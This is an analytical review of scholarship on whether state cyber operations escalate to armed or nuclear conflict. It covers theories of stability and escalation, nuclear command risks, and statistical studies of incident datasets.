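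If cyber operations change little, states have little reason to fight over them. If they can weaken a great power over twenty years, a government that sees itself losing may decide to use force while it still has the stronger army. Accepting persistence theorists' claim that cyber operations can shift power therefore makes it harder to share their confidence that the competition will stay below armed conflict. They can reply that a losing state would do better to compete harder in networks, which is much cheaper than a war. That is a good answer for the United States, which has plenty of room to improve, but it is less reassuring for a state that has tried to keep up and failed.

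### The 2026 exchange over stability

In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), Healey and Jack Snyder, a Columbia political scientist, examine the persistence theorists' claims about stability. They accept that disrupting hackers may be sound practice but doubt that it will produce lasting stability.

Healey and Snyder call a system stable if it corrects itself, as a thermostat does. Some rivalries do this. An expanding empire finds each new province harder to hold than the last, until further conquest is not worth the effort. Two rival armies can reach a stable balance if each dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack. Healey and Snyder find no similar correction in cyberspace, where the main powers are used to easy gains at little apparent risk.

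How dangerous permanent competition is depends on what the rivals want. In a "balanced competition", neither side seeks overall supremacy or thinks it possible. Each tries to gain as much as it can within a limited sphere, as companies do in a market. Such a competition can stay limited without any agreement, because each side can see that escalation would do it more harm than good. Healey and Snyder think cyber persistence theory tends to describe competition this way.

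In a "competition for dominance", each side still avoids all-out escalation but hopes to shift the balance decisively and then enforce its own rules. Losing would mean living under the other side's rules, so each is tempted to take bigger risks, hoping the other will give way first. Agreed limits would be more valuable than in a balanced competition, but harder to get.

Healey and Snyder think the world has moved towards competition for dominance. The Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber has said the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". In their reading, Putin believes he must destabilise the West to be secure, and Xi Jinping believes China must steal technology and be able to threaten American infrastructure. These aims clash, so the three governments are unlikely to recognise the same limits.

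They also question whether states can learn limits by exchanging attacks. The closest model is tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament. In each of many rounds, two players chose either to cooperate, which here would mean respecting a limit, or to defect, which would mean breaking it. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If both players respect the limit in a round, each scores 3. If both break it, each scores 1. If only one breaks it, that player scores 5 and the other scores 0.

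Two such players do well until one of them makes a mistake. If the first wrongly thinks the second has broken a limit, it retaliates in the next round. The second copies that a round later, when the first is already cooperating again, and they keep taking turns to retaliate. Their average score per round falls from 3 to 2.5. Another mistake can leave both defecting every round, which lowers the average to 1.

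Governments make this kind of mistake. US intelligence agencies concluded that Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he saw the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal as American operations against Russia. His interference then angered Americans, who saw it as unprovoked. Healey and Snyder add that different parts of a government can respond differently to the same intrusion. The US military might not punish an intrusion it regards as ordinary spying, while the Justice Department indicts the people who carried it out.

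A player can escape the cycle by sometimes leaving an apparent offence unanswered, and governments have left a great many cyber operations unanswered. This is a reason to think the past was less dangerous than Healey and Snyder's feedback loops suggest. It also supports their criticism of persistent engagement, because a military that answers more offences has fewer chances to let a misunderstanding end without retaliation.

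They also point out that hostile activity has not obviously fallen in eight years of persistent engagement, while the consequences of cyber campaigns have kept getting worse. One of the steepest falls they know of followed political pressure. In 2013 the Obama administration made Chinese theft of commercial secrets a central issue in relations with Beijing, and China later cut such operations drastically. The lack of a fall since 2018 is weaker evidence against the policy than it seems, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been under a more passive one. But Healey asked in 2018 for criteria that would show whether the new approach was failing, and without them its supporters can always say it needs more time.

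Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026) replied in October with *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*. They welcome criticism as a way to make the theory more precise, and they think the debate matters in practice because the theory has spread through the cyber strategies of many countries and the work of agencies outside the military. Its spread shows that officials find the theory useful, but not that it makes anyone safer. If several rivals adopt it at once, each will try to take the initiative from the others.

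The theorists' earlier work suggests an answer to the complaint about attack numbers. If defence never wears an attacker down, there is no reason to expect fewer attacks, and a state could still be doing well if its rivals gained less from the same number. Lowy Institute's *Binary error*, a review of their book, reports that they consider cyberspace stable as a whole because it is so resilient. By that standard, endless hacking is stable if it never leads to war. Healey and Snyder want attacks to become fewer or less severe, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things. But the theorists also promised clearer limits on what states do to each other, and worsening consequences count against that promise.

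The theorists' case about armed conflict rests on rivals wanting to advance their interests while avoiding war. Healey and Snyder think this desire may explain the calm better than anything about networks does, and Healey has also explored this idea with Robert Jervis. Great powers have avoided attacking one another directly by any means for decades. Many observers have argued that competition for colonies gave Europe's powers a similar outlet in the thirty years before 1914, but Healey and Snyder point out that this outlet eventually failed to prevent war.

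## The view that past calm depended on peacetime conditions

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, develop the idea that past cyber operations seldom led to fighting because the governments wanted to avoid a war. They usually side with the pessimists, but they accept the optimists' account of the past. They doubt the pattern will continue unless "the next few decades generally resemble the past few". They use "situational cyber stability" to mean that the same operation can calm relations between two states or inflame them, depending on how close the states already are to war.

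### One intrusion, in peacetime and near war

Suppose State A has had secret access for two years to the computers that schedule fuel and spare parts for State B's air force. It can shut them down for about two days before B's technicians restore them.

Suppose that in a quiet year B shoots down one of A's drones, and A's newspapers demand a response. A's president uses a cyber operation to stop the computers that manage fuel for B's aircraft. B doesn't urgently need the aircraft, nobody gets hurt, and B's government blames a software fault. Healey and Jervis call this "pressure release". They expect it when there is no major crisis, or when both sides badly want to limit one, because an operation seems less threatening if it kills nobody, has temporary effects and stays secret. In their example, the United States and Iran, Trump cancelled an airstrike in June 2019 that might have killed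 about 150 people, and Iran did not respond with force to the American cyber operation. In September 2020, American and allied officials told *The New York Times* that Iran's supreme leader was blocking any large, direct retaliation and allowing only cyber operations for the time being. Both governments seem to have used cyber operations to release pressure, which is better evidence than a single cancelled strike, though we still don't know what either would have done without them.

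Now suppose A has the same access while the two navies face each other around a disputed island and both governments expect war within days. Two days without fuel could decide who controls the air. A's commanders know that B is searching its networks and may find the code by morning, so they urge the president to use it tonight. If A stops the computers, B's government will probably take it as the start of an invasion and bomb A's airfields while it still has aircraft ready to fly. If B finds the code first, it has much the same reason to strike. The code would do the same damage as in the quiet year, but losing two days of fuel now matters far more, and each side expects the other to attack.

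Healey and Jervis call this reversal the "escalation inversion". It requires an acute crisis in which war seems likely anyway, so that going first looks better than waiting. They compare it to the mobilisation timetables of 1914. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told them that the incentives to open any war with a significant attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". The inversion can occur whether or not such an attack would work, because leaders only have to believe that it might.

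"Pull out the big guns" is a related mechanism, in which the danger of war makes cyber operations more aggressive. It depends on frequent crises. After the third confrontation in two years, A might move from targeting fuel schedules to targeting the power supply of B's bases, and B would be less inclined to blame a software fault. A government that expects to fight soon will also accept an unreliable weapon, though A could still hit only the systems it had already broken into.

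A "Spark" can start a conflict without an earlier crisis, because competition over networks that states consider vital creates enough tension by itself. For example, one state's code might spread by mistake to another's air traffic control system and make two airliners collide. Healey and Jervis argue that this is becoming more likely because cyber conflict keeps intensifying. The Pentagon's central cyber force had no staff in 1988, about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. But the internet also grew enormously, so the staff numbers alone are weak evidence that conflict intensified. Healey and Jervis have better evidence that familiar techniques became bolder. The intruders in the 2008 presidential campaigns only read what they found, while in 2016 Russia released what it stole. Still, thirty years of bolder operations without a war also suggest that this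 kind of escalation is hard to trigger.

The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that a surprise cyberattack would gain the attacker much, because it occupies no territory and the victim can still fight while it restores power. This is a strong reason for a careful government not to try one. It is less likely to deter a government that expects to lose a long war and sees no better time to attack, which was roughly Japan's position in December 1941.

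Expecting an adversary to show restraint could encourage a state to take more risks. Optimists find reassurance in survey evidence that Americans are reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force, but Healey and Jervis think a rival might read it as permission to attack. An article in War on the Rocks similarly warned that Russian or Western leaders could step up cyberattacks during the war in Ukraine, wrongly assuming that nobody would respond militarily.

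### Amplifiers and dampeners

Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, restate the dispute in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps systems steady. A dampener is negative feedback, which pushes a disturbed system back towards where it was, as good tyres help a driver recover from a skid. An amplifier is positive feedback, which makes the disturbance bigger, as ice makes a skid worse.

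An exchange of attacks dies out if its "gain", the size of each response relative to what provoked it, is below 1, and grows if the gain is above 1. If each retaliation does half as much harm as the act before it, an initial attack of size 1 leads to responses of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the total harm never exceeds 2. If each retaliation is instead 20% bigger than the act before it, the tenth is about six times the size of the original attack, and later ones are bigger still. A small change in how governments respond could therefore turn a calm system into a dangerous one without much warning.

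The "lag" before a response arrives also matters. A government might take a year to discover an intrusion, identify the culprit and retaliate. By then the original intruder may have forgotten the operation, or may never have thought it provocative, and will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Secrecy makes this misreading more likely. Healey and Jervis estimate that only a few dozen American officials know everything the United States and a particular rival are doing to each other.

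Healey and Singh's dampeners include most of what the optimists rely on, such as deterrence, tacit bargaining, long preparation and reversible effects. Their amplifiers include weaker international institutions, flaws shared by thousands of organisations, and dozens of new cyber commands that need to justify their budgets. Uncertainty about how a rival will react can be either a dampener or an amplifier. It may make a leader cautious, but a leader who is already angry may hit back anyway.

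They think the gain has been high within networks, where operations have kept getting more aggressive, and low between networks and armed force. This fits the record well, but the theory could also have fitted several different records. Nobody has measured the gain, and Healey and Jervis admit that almost none of the research systematically measures which actions lead to which responses. Until someone does, the theory is mainly useful for framing the question. It also identifies a worrying case, in which great powers become more willing to fight and the dampeners weaken just as crises become more frequent. Healey and Singh take Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as a sign that some dampeners disappear when a state wants to hurt its enemy.

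### The security dilemma in networks

Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains how two states that only want to protect themselves could still provoke each other. A state that wants to know what attacks a rival is preparing has to look inside the rival's networks. The rival finds the intruder and can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, so it breaks into more of the first state's networks to find out. The first state discovers this and responds with "still more intrusive collection" (quoted in Healey and Jervis).

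This partly answers Beckerman, who argued that cyber weapons can't cause an arms race because nobody can count them. In Buchanan's account, states react to an intruder they have found, so they don't need to count weapons.

Jervis argued in 1978 that a security dilemma is "doubly dangerous" if attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. He and Healey think cyberspace meets both conditions and adds three more dangers: many states and groups take part, they use their capabilities constantly instead of storing them, and even experts can't reliably predict the effects. The Lonergans and Lindsay both question whether attackers have a general advantage, so the first condition is doubtful. But an intruder's purpose is hard to judge whichever side has the advantage.

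Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, applied the idea to the United States and China because they expected any such effect to be easiest to find in a crisis between those two. A government that found an intruder in a military command network during such a crisis might see a serious threat and use force to prevent an attack. It might instead use force mainly for reasons it already had, with the intrusion deciding a close choice. It might decide that the rival is bluffing, or take the threat seriously but hold back because war would be worse. Only the first response would show that the intrusion itself had caused the escalation.

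The intruder would struggle to reassure the victim. To explain what it was doing, it would have to reveal which networks it had entered, and the victim could then remove it. The victim would also have little reason to believe the explanation, since the intruder could change its mind.

American officials recognised that a rival might mistake spying for preparation for an attack, although Buchanan and Cunningham thought recent changes in US strategy could increase the risk. Chinese writers recognised that the two are hard to tell apart but did not discuss how this might cause escalation. The two countries had no crisis hotline for cyber incidents, the prospects for official talks were poor, and their cyber doctrines were at different stages of development. Buchanan and Cunningham concede that their evidence could also support the view that cyber technology adds no such risk of escalation. They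 reject that view partly because they found no sign that China had studied the danger carefully, but a lack of careful study does not show that the danger is large.

Adam Segal, in *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, expects both governments to accept cyber espionage as a permanent part of their relationship, which should make them less likely to react to it. But he also thinks China might use disruptive attacks as signals during a crisis, and that these signals could provoke an armed response because they are hard to read.

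### Acton's routes to nuclear escalation

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes several ways a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side planning it. Intruders in the systems that detect a nuclear attack and carry orders to the missiles could cause this, and so could the mere fear of such intruders.

One path to escalation begins with a state's fear of losing its nuclear weapons before it can use them. Suppose that during a conventional war Chinese leaders come to believe that American hackers can interrupt their launch orders. Acton doubts that anyone could build a permanent "kill switch", since a state with enough time would find another way to send orders. But even a "pause button" might give American missiles time to destroy most Chinese launchers, leaving American defences to deal with the few that survived. China would then have a reason to act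 before the pause began, even if the hackers had done nothing. Acton thinks it would be more likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, to frighten the United States into backing down, than to attempt an all-out first strike. Or it might disperse its mobile launchers or authorise officers in advance to fire ("pre-delegation"), which would make nuclear use more likely later.

Espionage could create the same pressure. The United States has a purely defensive reason to watch Chinese nuclear forces, which is to see whether they are about to launch. If Chinese technicians found American code in the command system, they might not be able to work out its purpose before their leaders had to decide what to do. Even if they were certain the code was only for spying, the stolen data could help American missiles find Chinese launchers. Finding an intruder in the network is also more alarming than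 being watched by satellite, because it proves that some defences have failed, while a state usually can't tell whether its camouflage has worked.

Code meant for conventional forces could also spread to nuclear systems. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so it is hard to keep the networks that support the two kinds of forces completely separate.

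A state might also blame the wrong enemy. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered intruders in its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that officials had "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The case shows how easily officials in a crisis can suspect the enemy they already face. But nobody retaliated against Iraq for the hacking, so a wrong guess need not lead to escalation.

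Finally, operators might suspect an attack when a worn-out component has failed, perhaps because they would otherwise be blamed for the failure. Finding no evidence of an attack would not fully reassure them, because a skilled attack can leave no trace.

The United States was less afraid of losing its whole arsenal, so it faced a different risk. If it wrongly concluded that Russia was attacking its early-warning system, it might think Russia was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly kept the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

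A team of American and Chinese researchers studied these dangers for four years and concluded that nobody could eliminate them. One practical reason, reported in Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), is that cyber and nuclear staff rarely work together, so hackers may not realise how an intrusion would look to the other side's nuclear commanders. However, Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses that gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and controlling them secretly is extremely difficult. That difficulty makes a successful attack less likely but does little to prevent a false alarm.

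### The argument in 2026

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that too much of this literature relies on guesses about both what hackers can do and how leaders would react. She proposes looking at how each country's nuclear network is built.

A network with a few large hubs can fail after losing one or two of them. If those hubs serve only nuclear forces, an attacker can be fairly confident of an attack's effect and may be tempted to strike first. If they also serve conventional forces, an enemy fighting an ordinary war may hit them without meaning to threaten the nuclear weapons. A network of many small, interconnected parts is much harder to disable, but if nuclear and conventional forces share it, it may become so complicated that a fault causes an unintended launch. The safest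 design has many small parts and serves only nuclear forces, but it is the most expensive and least efficient.

American warning systems now use so many sensors that blinding one achieves little, but they have also become more vulnerable because the data flow into a few processing centres. Schneider worries most about an attacker who corrupts those data. As a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean invasion. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague could tell her which sensor tended to malfunction at that time of day. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 podcast from Texas National Security Review, she says that with today's many sensors she would have to believe everything on the screen or nothing. She adds that AI systems designed to make users confident in their output could make false data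 more dangerous.

Her work also challenges the idea that uncertainty is the main danger. In her games, uncertainty about cyber operations made players anxious and slow, and they tended to hold back. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) points to confidence, perhaps misplaced, as a danger. A government that is sure its hackers have disabled the other side's missiles may be more likely to start a nuclear war than one that has just found an intruder in its network. Schneider has not fully settled which danger is greater. Her article treats accidents caused by corrupted data as the more likely risk, but in the podcast she says that wars have usually begun deliberately.

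### What would count as evidence

Sceptics reply that nearly all of this is deduction. Schneider notes that no cyber operation has led a state to use nuclear weapons, and that scholars love the idea of inadvertent escalation even though it is very hard to prove. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022), which argues that cyber operations make crises more dangerous, acknowledges that its case rests mostly on deductive work.

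The optimists' evidence is also limited. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses argues that the studies behind the off-ramp theory were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm military crises, so applying them to crises is extrapolation. Years without a serious crisis between great powers are weak evidence of how cyber operations would affect one.

Each claim does predict something that historians or intelligence agencies could look for.

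| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | Records show that a leader would have ordered a strike without a cyber option | The leader had already rejected the strike, or ordered it anyway |
| Spark | A cyber operation outside any crisis leads to military alerts or force | Operations grow more harmful and victims still avoid force |
| Pull out the big guns | Cyberattacks become more severe as war approaches | States keep to their peacetime limits, or lack the access to do more |
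| Escalation inversion | A government attacks early because it fears losing its access | Governments approach war and leave good cyber options unused |
| Security dilemma in networks | A government mistakes defensive spying for attack preparation and retaliates | Governments find intruders during a crisis and treat them as spies |
| Fear of losing nuclear weapons | Leaders disperse or pre-delegate weapons because of a cyber threat | Leaders find a serious intrusion and change nothing |
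| Espionage in nuclear systems mistaken for attack | A state raises its nuclear alert after finding a spy's code | It finds such code in a crisis and only removes it |
| Spreading code, wrong culprit or false alarm | A state raises its nuclear alert over an accident or a third party's hack | Operators repeatedly find the real cause before anyone acts |

A few calm crises would not disprove the more alarming claims. If cyber operations turned one serious crisis in twenty into a war, we would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten crises without a war. We could therefore learn more from near misses than from outcomes, especially about nuclear weapons, but the governments that know about near misses have strong reasons to keep them secret.

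## How often force has followed cyber operations in the incident records

Many cyber operations become public, although governments can hide their near misses. Political scientists have been counting the public operations for more than a decade, and their counts are the main evidence that armed retaliation is rare. This evidence is less direct than it looks, because the researchers have mostly recorded whether victims hacked back, not whether they used force.

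### How the researchers count

Many of the figures in this debate come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues maintain. It covers pairs of rival states, meaning countries with long-standing hostility and a series of past confrontations. The researchers started with other scholars' lists of rivals, then added four of Russia's post-Soviet rivals: Estonia, Lithuania, Georgia and Ukraine (Fischerkeller 2021, *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*). For each pair, they searched public sources for malicious interference by one state with the other's code or hardware. They leave out ordinary crime and attacks by independent groups, but flag operations that a third party carried out.

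Each entry needs a news report and, since the latest release, a technical report on the same incident. Several people collect the data, and the team leaders check every entry. The coders record who attacked whom, how and for what purpose, and grade the harm on the ten-point scale described earlier. Probing a network scores 1, and scores of 7 and above would mean lasting national damage and deaths.

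Valeriano and Jensen (2019) say in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* that a single operation, which is recorded as one entry, might involve thousands or even millions of separate intrusions. A year of deceptive emails to one ministry's staff could therefore count once. Counting this way suits a study of government decisions, but it makes every percentage depend on where the coders thought one operation ended and the next began.

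An early version of the dataset listed 110 incidents from 2001 to 2011. Version 1.5, which Valeriano and Jensen used, has 272 operations from 2000 to 2016: 148 of espionage, 89 of disruption and 35 of degradation. The newest, version 2.0, came out in 2022 and has 433 incidents up to 2020. According to the Modern War Institute article that announced it, the number of incidents scoring 4 had more than doubled, to 115, and the share that won any political concession from the victim had fallen from 4.5% to 2.8%. The same article gives the size of version 1.5 as 266, not 272.

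### How often victims hacked back

For each of the 272 operations, the coders looked for the victim's most severe cyber response within a year and graded it on the same scale. The table groups Valeriano and Jensen's published scores.

| Original operation | Total | No cyber reply | Reply scoring 1 to 3 | Reply scoring 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 107 | 19 | 22 |
| Disruption | 89 | 59 | 23 | 7 |
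| Degradation | 35 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| All | 272 | 184 | 53 | 35 |

Victims hacked back after 88 operations, or 32%. (The paper's text gives 89, which doesn't fit its table.) No reply scored above 6 for severity, and Valeriano and Jensen found that replies were usually no more severe than the original operation.

These figures are about the closest anyone has come to measuring Healey and Singh's "gain". Healey and Singh thought it was high within networks, but judging by the figures, responses were usually no bigger than what provoked them. Both could be partly right, because operations can become more aggressive over the years for reasons other than retaliation.

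Valeriano and Jensen say that the pattern is much the same for all three kinds of operation, but in their data victims hacked back after 49% of degradation operations, compared with 34% of disruptions and 28% of espionage operations. The 49% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 35 cases. Still, a higher rate after degradation is what one would expect if governments react more to greater harm, which is a reason to doubt that they would remain restrained after a much worse attack. The stronger replies to espionage probably reflect mostly American policy, since 25 of the 35 replies that scored 4 or more were American counterattacks against Russian and Chinese hackers.

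The one-year limit could make the count of replies too low or too high. In 2011 defenders still took more than a year on average to discover a breach, and a reply after the limit would not count. But some rivals hack each other constantly, so the coders may have counted as replies some operations that would have happened anyway.

### How often force followed

The table leaves out every non-cyber response, and Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge in a note that there may have been some. The coders did not check for armed retaliation here, so we can't count the 272 operations as cases without it, or use the table to measure how often victims used force.

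*Cyber Spillover* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) looked directly for force by comparing an early version of the incident data, with 110 incidents, with the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, which records occasions when one state used, displayed or threatened force against another. Three of the 110 incidents were connected to such a dispute. Only one of them, the Russian campaign against Georgian websites around the five-day war of August 2008, came before the dispute. Valeriano and Maness doubt that the campaign caused the war, because Russia could have invaded without it and used it mainly to frighten and confuse Georgians.

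In the other two cases the hacking did not come first. One was part of a territorial confrontation between China and Japan in the East China Sea. In the other, Syria defaced the US State Department's website after the American ambassador visited the besieged city of Hama.

Valeriano and Maness found no incident in eleven years that clearly led even to a threat of force. This is better evidence of restraint than an absence of wars would be, because a threat alone would have counted. But the finding doesn't show whether threats and fighting are more or less common when states also hack each other. We need that comparison because rivals threaten each other from time to time regardless of any hacking.

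Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, join the cyber dataset to the data on militarized disputes to test whether cyber operations complement force or substitute for it. If they complement force, states should use the two together or one soon after the other, and the method is designed to distinguish these patterns. If they substitute for force, states that hack should fight less. Kostyuk and Gartzke summarise the results in an earlier article on Ukraine, *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion* (2022). Among rivals from 2000 to 2010, cyber operations were generally neither complements nor substitutes, and states mostly used them independently of force.

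This result fits poorly with both sides of the debate. Fighting should have been more common after cyber operations if they often provoked rivals, and less common if they often gave leaders a way to avoid force. Kostyuk and Gartzke accept individual exceptions, such as Stuxnet, which they think took the place of Israeli airstrikes. The result also doesn't rule out a link. Few cyber operations in those years came anywhere near a military dispute, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

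Kostyuk and Gartzke attribute the independence they found between cyber operations and military force partly to timing. Hackers prepare slowly, which makes their work hard to coordinate with events on the ground, while an artillery crew can keep firing as long as it has shells. States also use cyber operations and force for different ends. Hacking can steal designs or sway opinion, but a government that wants its neighbour's land has to send soldiers. Kostyuk and Gartzke expect armies to get better at combining hacking with force, so the independence may not last.

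They did find an indirect connection, which they call "indirect substitution". As a country gains internet access, it becomes more likely to take part in cyber conflict and less likely to take part in conventional conflict. They argue that information has become more valuable relative to territory, so states compete for it more and conquer less. Cyber conflict could therefore grow while conventional conflict declined, without any particular hack preventing a battle. However, internet access tends to rise with wealth and trade, which might discourage war even without cyber operations.

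### Hacking and fighting in Ukraine and Syria

Annual or monthly data on rivals can miss quick reactions. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, looked for such reactions in two wars already under way. For Ukraine, they collected 1,841 cyberattacks from August 2013 to February 2016 and 26,289 violent events from the last two years of that period. They kept only events that more than one source had reported. Their main analysis covers the heaviest fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015.

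They counted four things for each day: violence by government forces, violence by pro-Russian rebels, and hacking by supporters of each side. They then used a vector autoregression, a method that predicts each count from the recent values of all four. For government violence *G*, a simplified version that looks back one day is:

*G*(today) = *a* × *G*(yesterday) + *b* × rebel violence(yesterday) + *c* × pro-Ukrainian hacking(yesterday) + *d* × pro-rebel hacking(yesterday) + other factors

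The other factors include holidays, elections, ceasefires and the general trend. *d* would be above zero if rebel hackers provoked the army into fighting harder, and below zero if they intimidated or hampered it. A further check, the Granger test, shows whether knowing about yesterday's hacking improves the forecast of today's fighting.

Rebel and government violence each clearly helped to predict the other, but neither side's hacking significantly improved forecasts of the fighting. In forecasts 30 days ahead, unexpected changes in rebel violence accounted for about 7% of the variation in government violence, and changes in government violence accounted for 12% of the variation in rebel violence. Hacking accounted for at most 2% of the variation in fighting, an effect Kostyuk and Zhukov could not distinguish from chance. The hackers did not respond to one another either, as each side's hacking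 explained at most 0.1% of the variation in the other's.

The results for Syria, based on 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016, were similar. Some of the alternative models for Ukraine, especially those using weekly counts, did show links between hacking and fighting. These links did not form a consistent pattern, and anyone who runs that many tests should expect a few positive results by chance.

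Kostyuk and Zhukov give good evidence that low-level hacking did not make these wars more or less violent from day to day. This is unsurprising. One volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 76% of the attacks in the Ukrainian sample, and its leader said the country's security service had not taken up his offers to cooperate. Most of the attacks flooded or blocked websites, or took over security cameras. Some of the experts Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed thought Russia had saved its better access for spying, as the Lonergans' theory would predict.

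A larger problem with applying the study to the start of a war is that the two armies were already shelling each other and had decided to use force. The study can show that hacking didn't intensify the fighting, but not that hacking would be safe between countries at peace.

Network disruption also seems to have become more closely linked to fighting on the ground later. Kostyuk, Dainotti and colleagues used data on internet outages in the Russia–Ukraine war and found that disruption was more likely during mobile offensives. When the front was static, both sides had more reason to keep the internet working so that they could coordinate, spy and deceive. Bombing and power cuts can also cause outages, so the data don't measure hacking alone, but the pattern suggests that armies had begun to time network disruption to suit their operations.

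### Newer attempts to measure escalation

*Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (Clipea, 2026) compares 2,250 cyber incidents from EuRepoC with about 1.5 million events from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. The data are global and run from January 2020 to April 2025. The monthly totals are moderately correlated, at about 0.59, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with cyber incidents is 0.68 for shelling, air strikes and similar attacks, and close to zero for protests.

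This need not contradict the studies that found no link, because both totals grew over the period, and any two growing quantities tend to correlate, whether or not one affects the other. The correlation mostly disappears within individual countries. It is 0.04 for Ukraine as a target of hacking, 0.01 for Russia and −0.21 for the United States. These low figures don't rule out retaliation, because Clipea matched each country's cyber incidents with violence inside that country. If the United States bombed a rival that had hacked it, the bombing would not appear in the American total.

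Clipea also cites a 2025 study by Baronchelli and Ricciuti of rival states between 2000 and 2014. They analyzed the data by pair of states, which comes closer to testing for retaliation, and found that the same two states seldom used both cyber and physical means against each other.

A different kind of count seems to show that escalation is common. In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) examined 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 and labelled 33 of them escalatory. They classed another 15 as conflict without escalation and the remaining 6 as neither. The labels depend on a campaign's practical effects, its links to a state, its connection to a crisis and whether the attackers sustained it.

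None of those criteria requires the victim to have responded, so a long and damaging campaign during a crisis could count as escalatory even if the victim did nothing. "Escalation" here therefore has a different meaning from the one used so far. Arfaoui and colleagues say that their method finds more escalation than studies that look for military crises or armed conflict. Their figure of 33 is compatible with a very low rate of armed retaliation. It also isn't an estimate of how common escalation is among all cyber operations, because campaigns that attract enough attention to leave a detailed public record are likely to be unusually serious.

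Two people labelled the campaigns separately and disagreed on roughly one of the 47 that both assessed for escalation. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.948 out of 1. The main achievement is that different researchers can apply the rule in the same way, which much of the earlier work on escalation could not show. The agreement does not show that the rule picks out the campaigns most likely to lead to war.

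### What the records leave out

The obvious weakness of any public count is that some operations stay secret. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) argue that people exaggerate this problem, because intruders leave traces and their language, tools and motives often identify them. Valeriano and Maness accept that they can't observe failed attempts or operations still in progress, but argue that an incomplete record is a better basis for conclusions than a few famous cases.

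Incidents missing from the records could bias estimates of how often cyber operations lead to armed retaliation in either direction. A government can hide a hack much more easily than an airstrike, so most of the missing operations probably had no visible consequences, and including them would make retaliation look even rarer. But a government might bomb a rival partly because of a hack it never mentions, and researchers would then record the bombing without linking it to the hack.

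The focus on rival states excludes other relevant cases. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. Because Hamas is not a state, a dataset of rival states would leave out this strike, one of the few known examples of force against hackers. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which has wider rules for inclusion, lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024, nearly eight times as many as version 2.0 of the rivals dataset. Its four extra years of coverage can't account for the difference.

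National bias is harder to assess. People working for the US government contributed to version 2.0, and its creators admit that they can't remove the resulting bias, only try to limit it through openness and consistent rules. Version 2.0 contains more American operations than other collections, but only those publicly attributed to the United States, and governments and security companies may be less eager to expose an ally's hackers than a rival's.

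Fischerkeller accepts that cyber operations between rivals have not led to crisis or war, but he makes the more basic objection that we can't infer from this how they would affect a crisis that had already begun. A dispute is a kind of relationship between two states, and a crisis is a condition that may arise within it.

Scholars of conventional conflict learned to distinguish disputes from crises. Russel Leng and J. David Singer counted a militarized dispute as a crisis only if both sides threatened, displayed or used force, and 62% qualified. Joseph Hewitt used the stricter definition given earlier, which depends on what leaders perceive, and found that only 23% of militarized disputes included a crisis. Cyber disputes are much less dangerous at the outset, since most involve no threat of force. Fischerkeller concludes that none of the cyber disputes in Valeriano and colleagues' data was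 a crisis.

"Not one" may be too strong, since the campaign against Georgia accompanied a war, but a few exceptions would not make the inference sound. Nearly all of the operations took place when leaders had little reason to fear war, and Healey and Jervis, like the optimists, expect calm in those conditions. The dataset therefore can't show which view is right.

### What 272 quiet operations would prove

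Even if someone checked all 272 operations for armed responses and found none, the true risk could still be above zero, because a rare event may not occur in a sample that size. Statistical methods can give a rough upper limit on that risk.

Let *p* be the chance that any one operation draws armed force. If the operations are independent, the chance that none of the 272 does is (1 − *p*)²⁷². If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is 76%, so a record with no armed force would be unsurprising. If *p* is 3%, the chance is about 1 in 4,000, so we can practically rule out a value that high. By convention, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a record would have a 5% chance, which here is about 1.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases (3/272) gives nearly the same answer.

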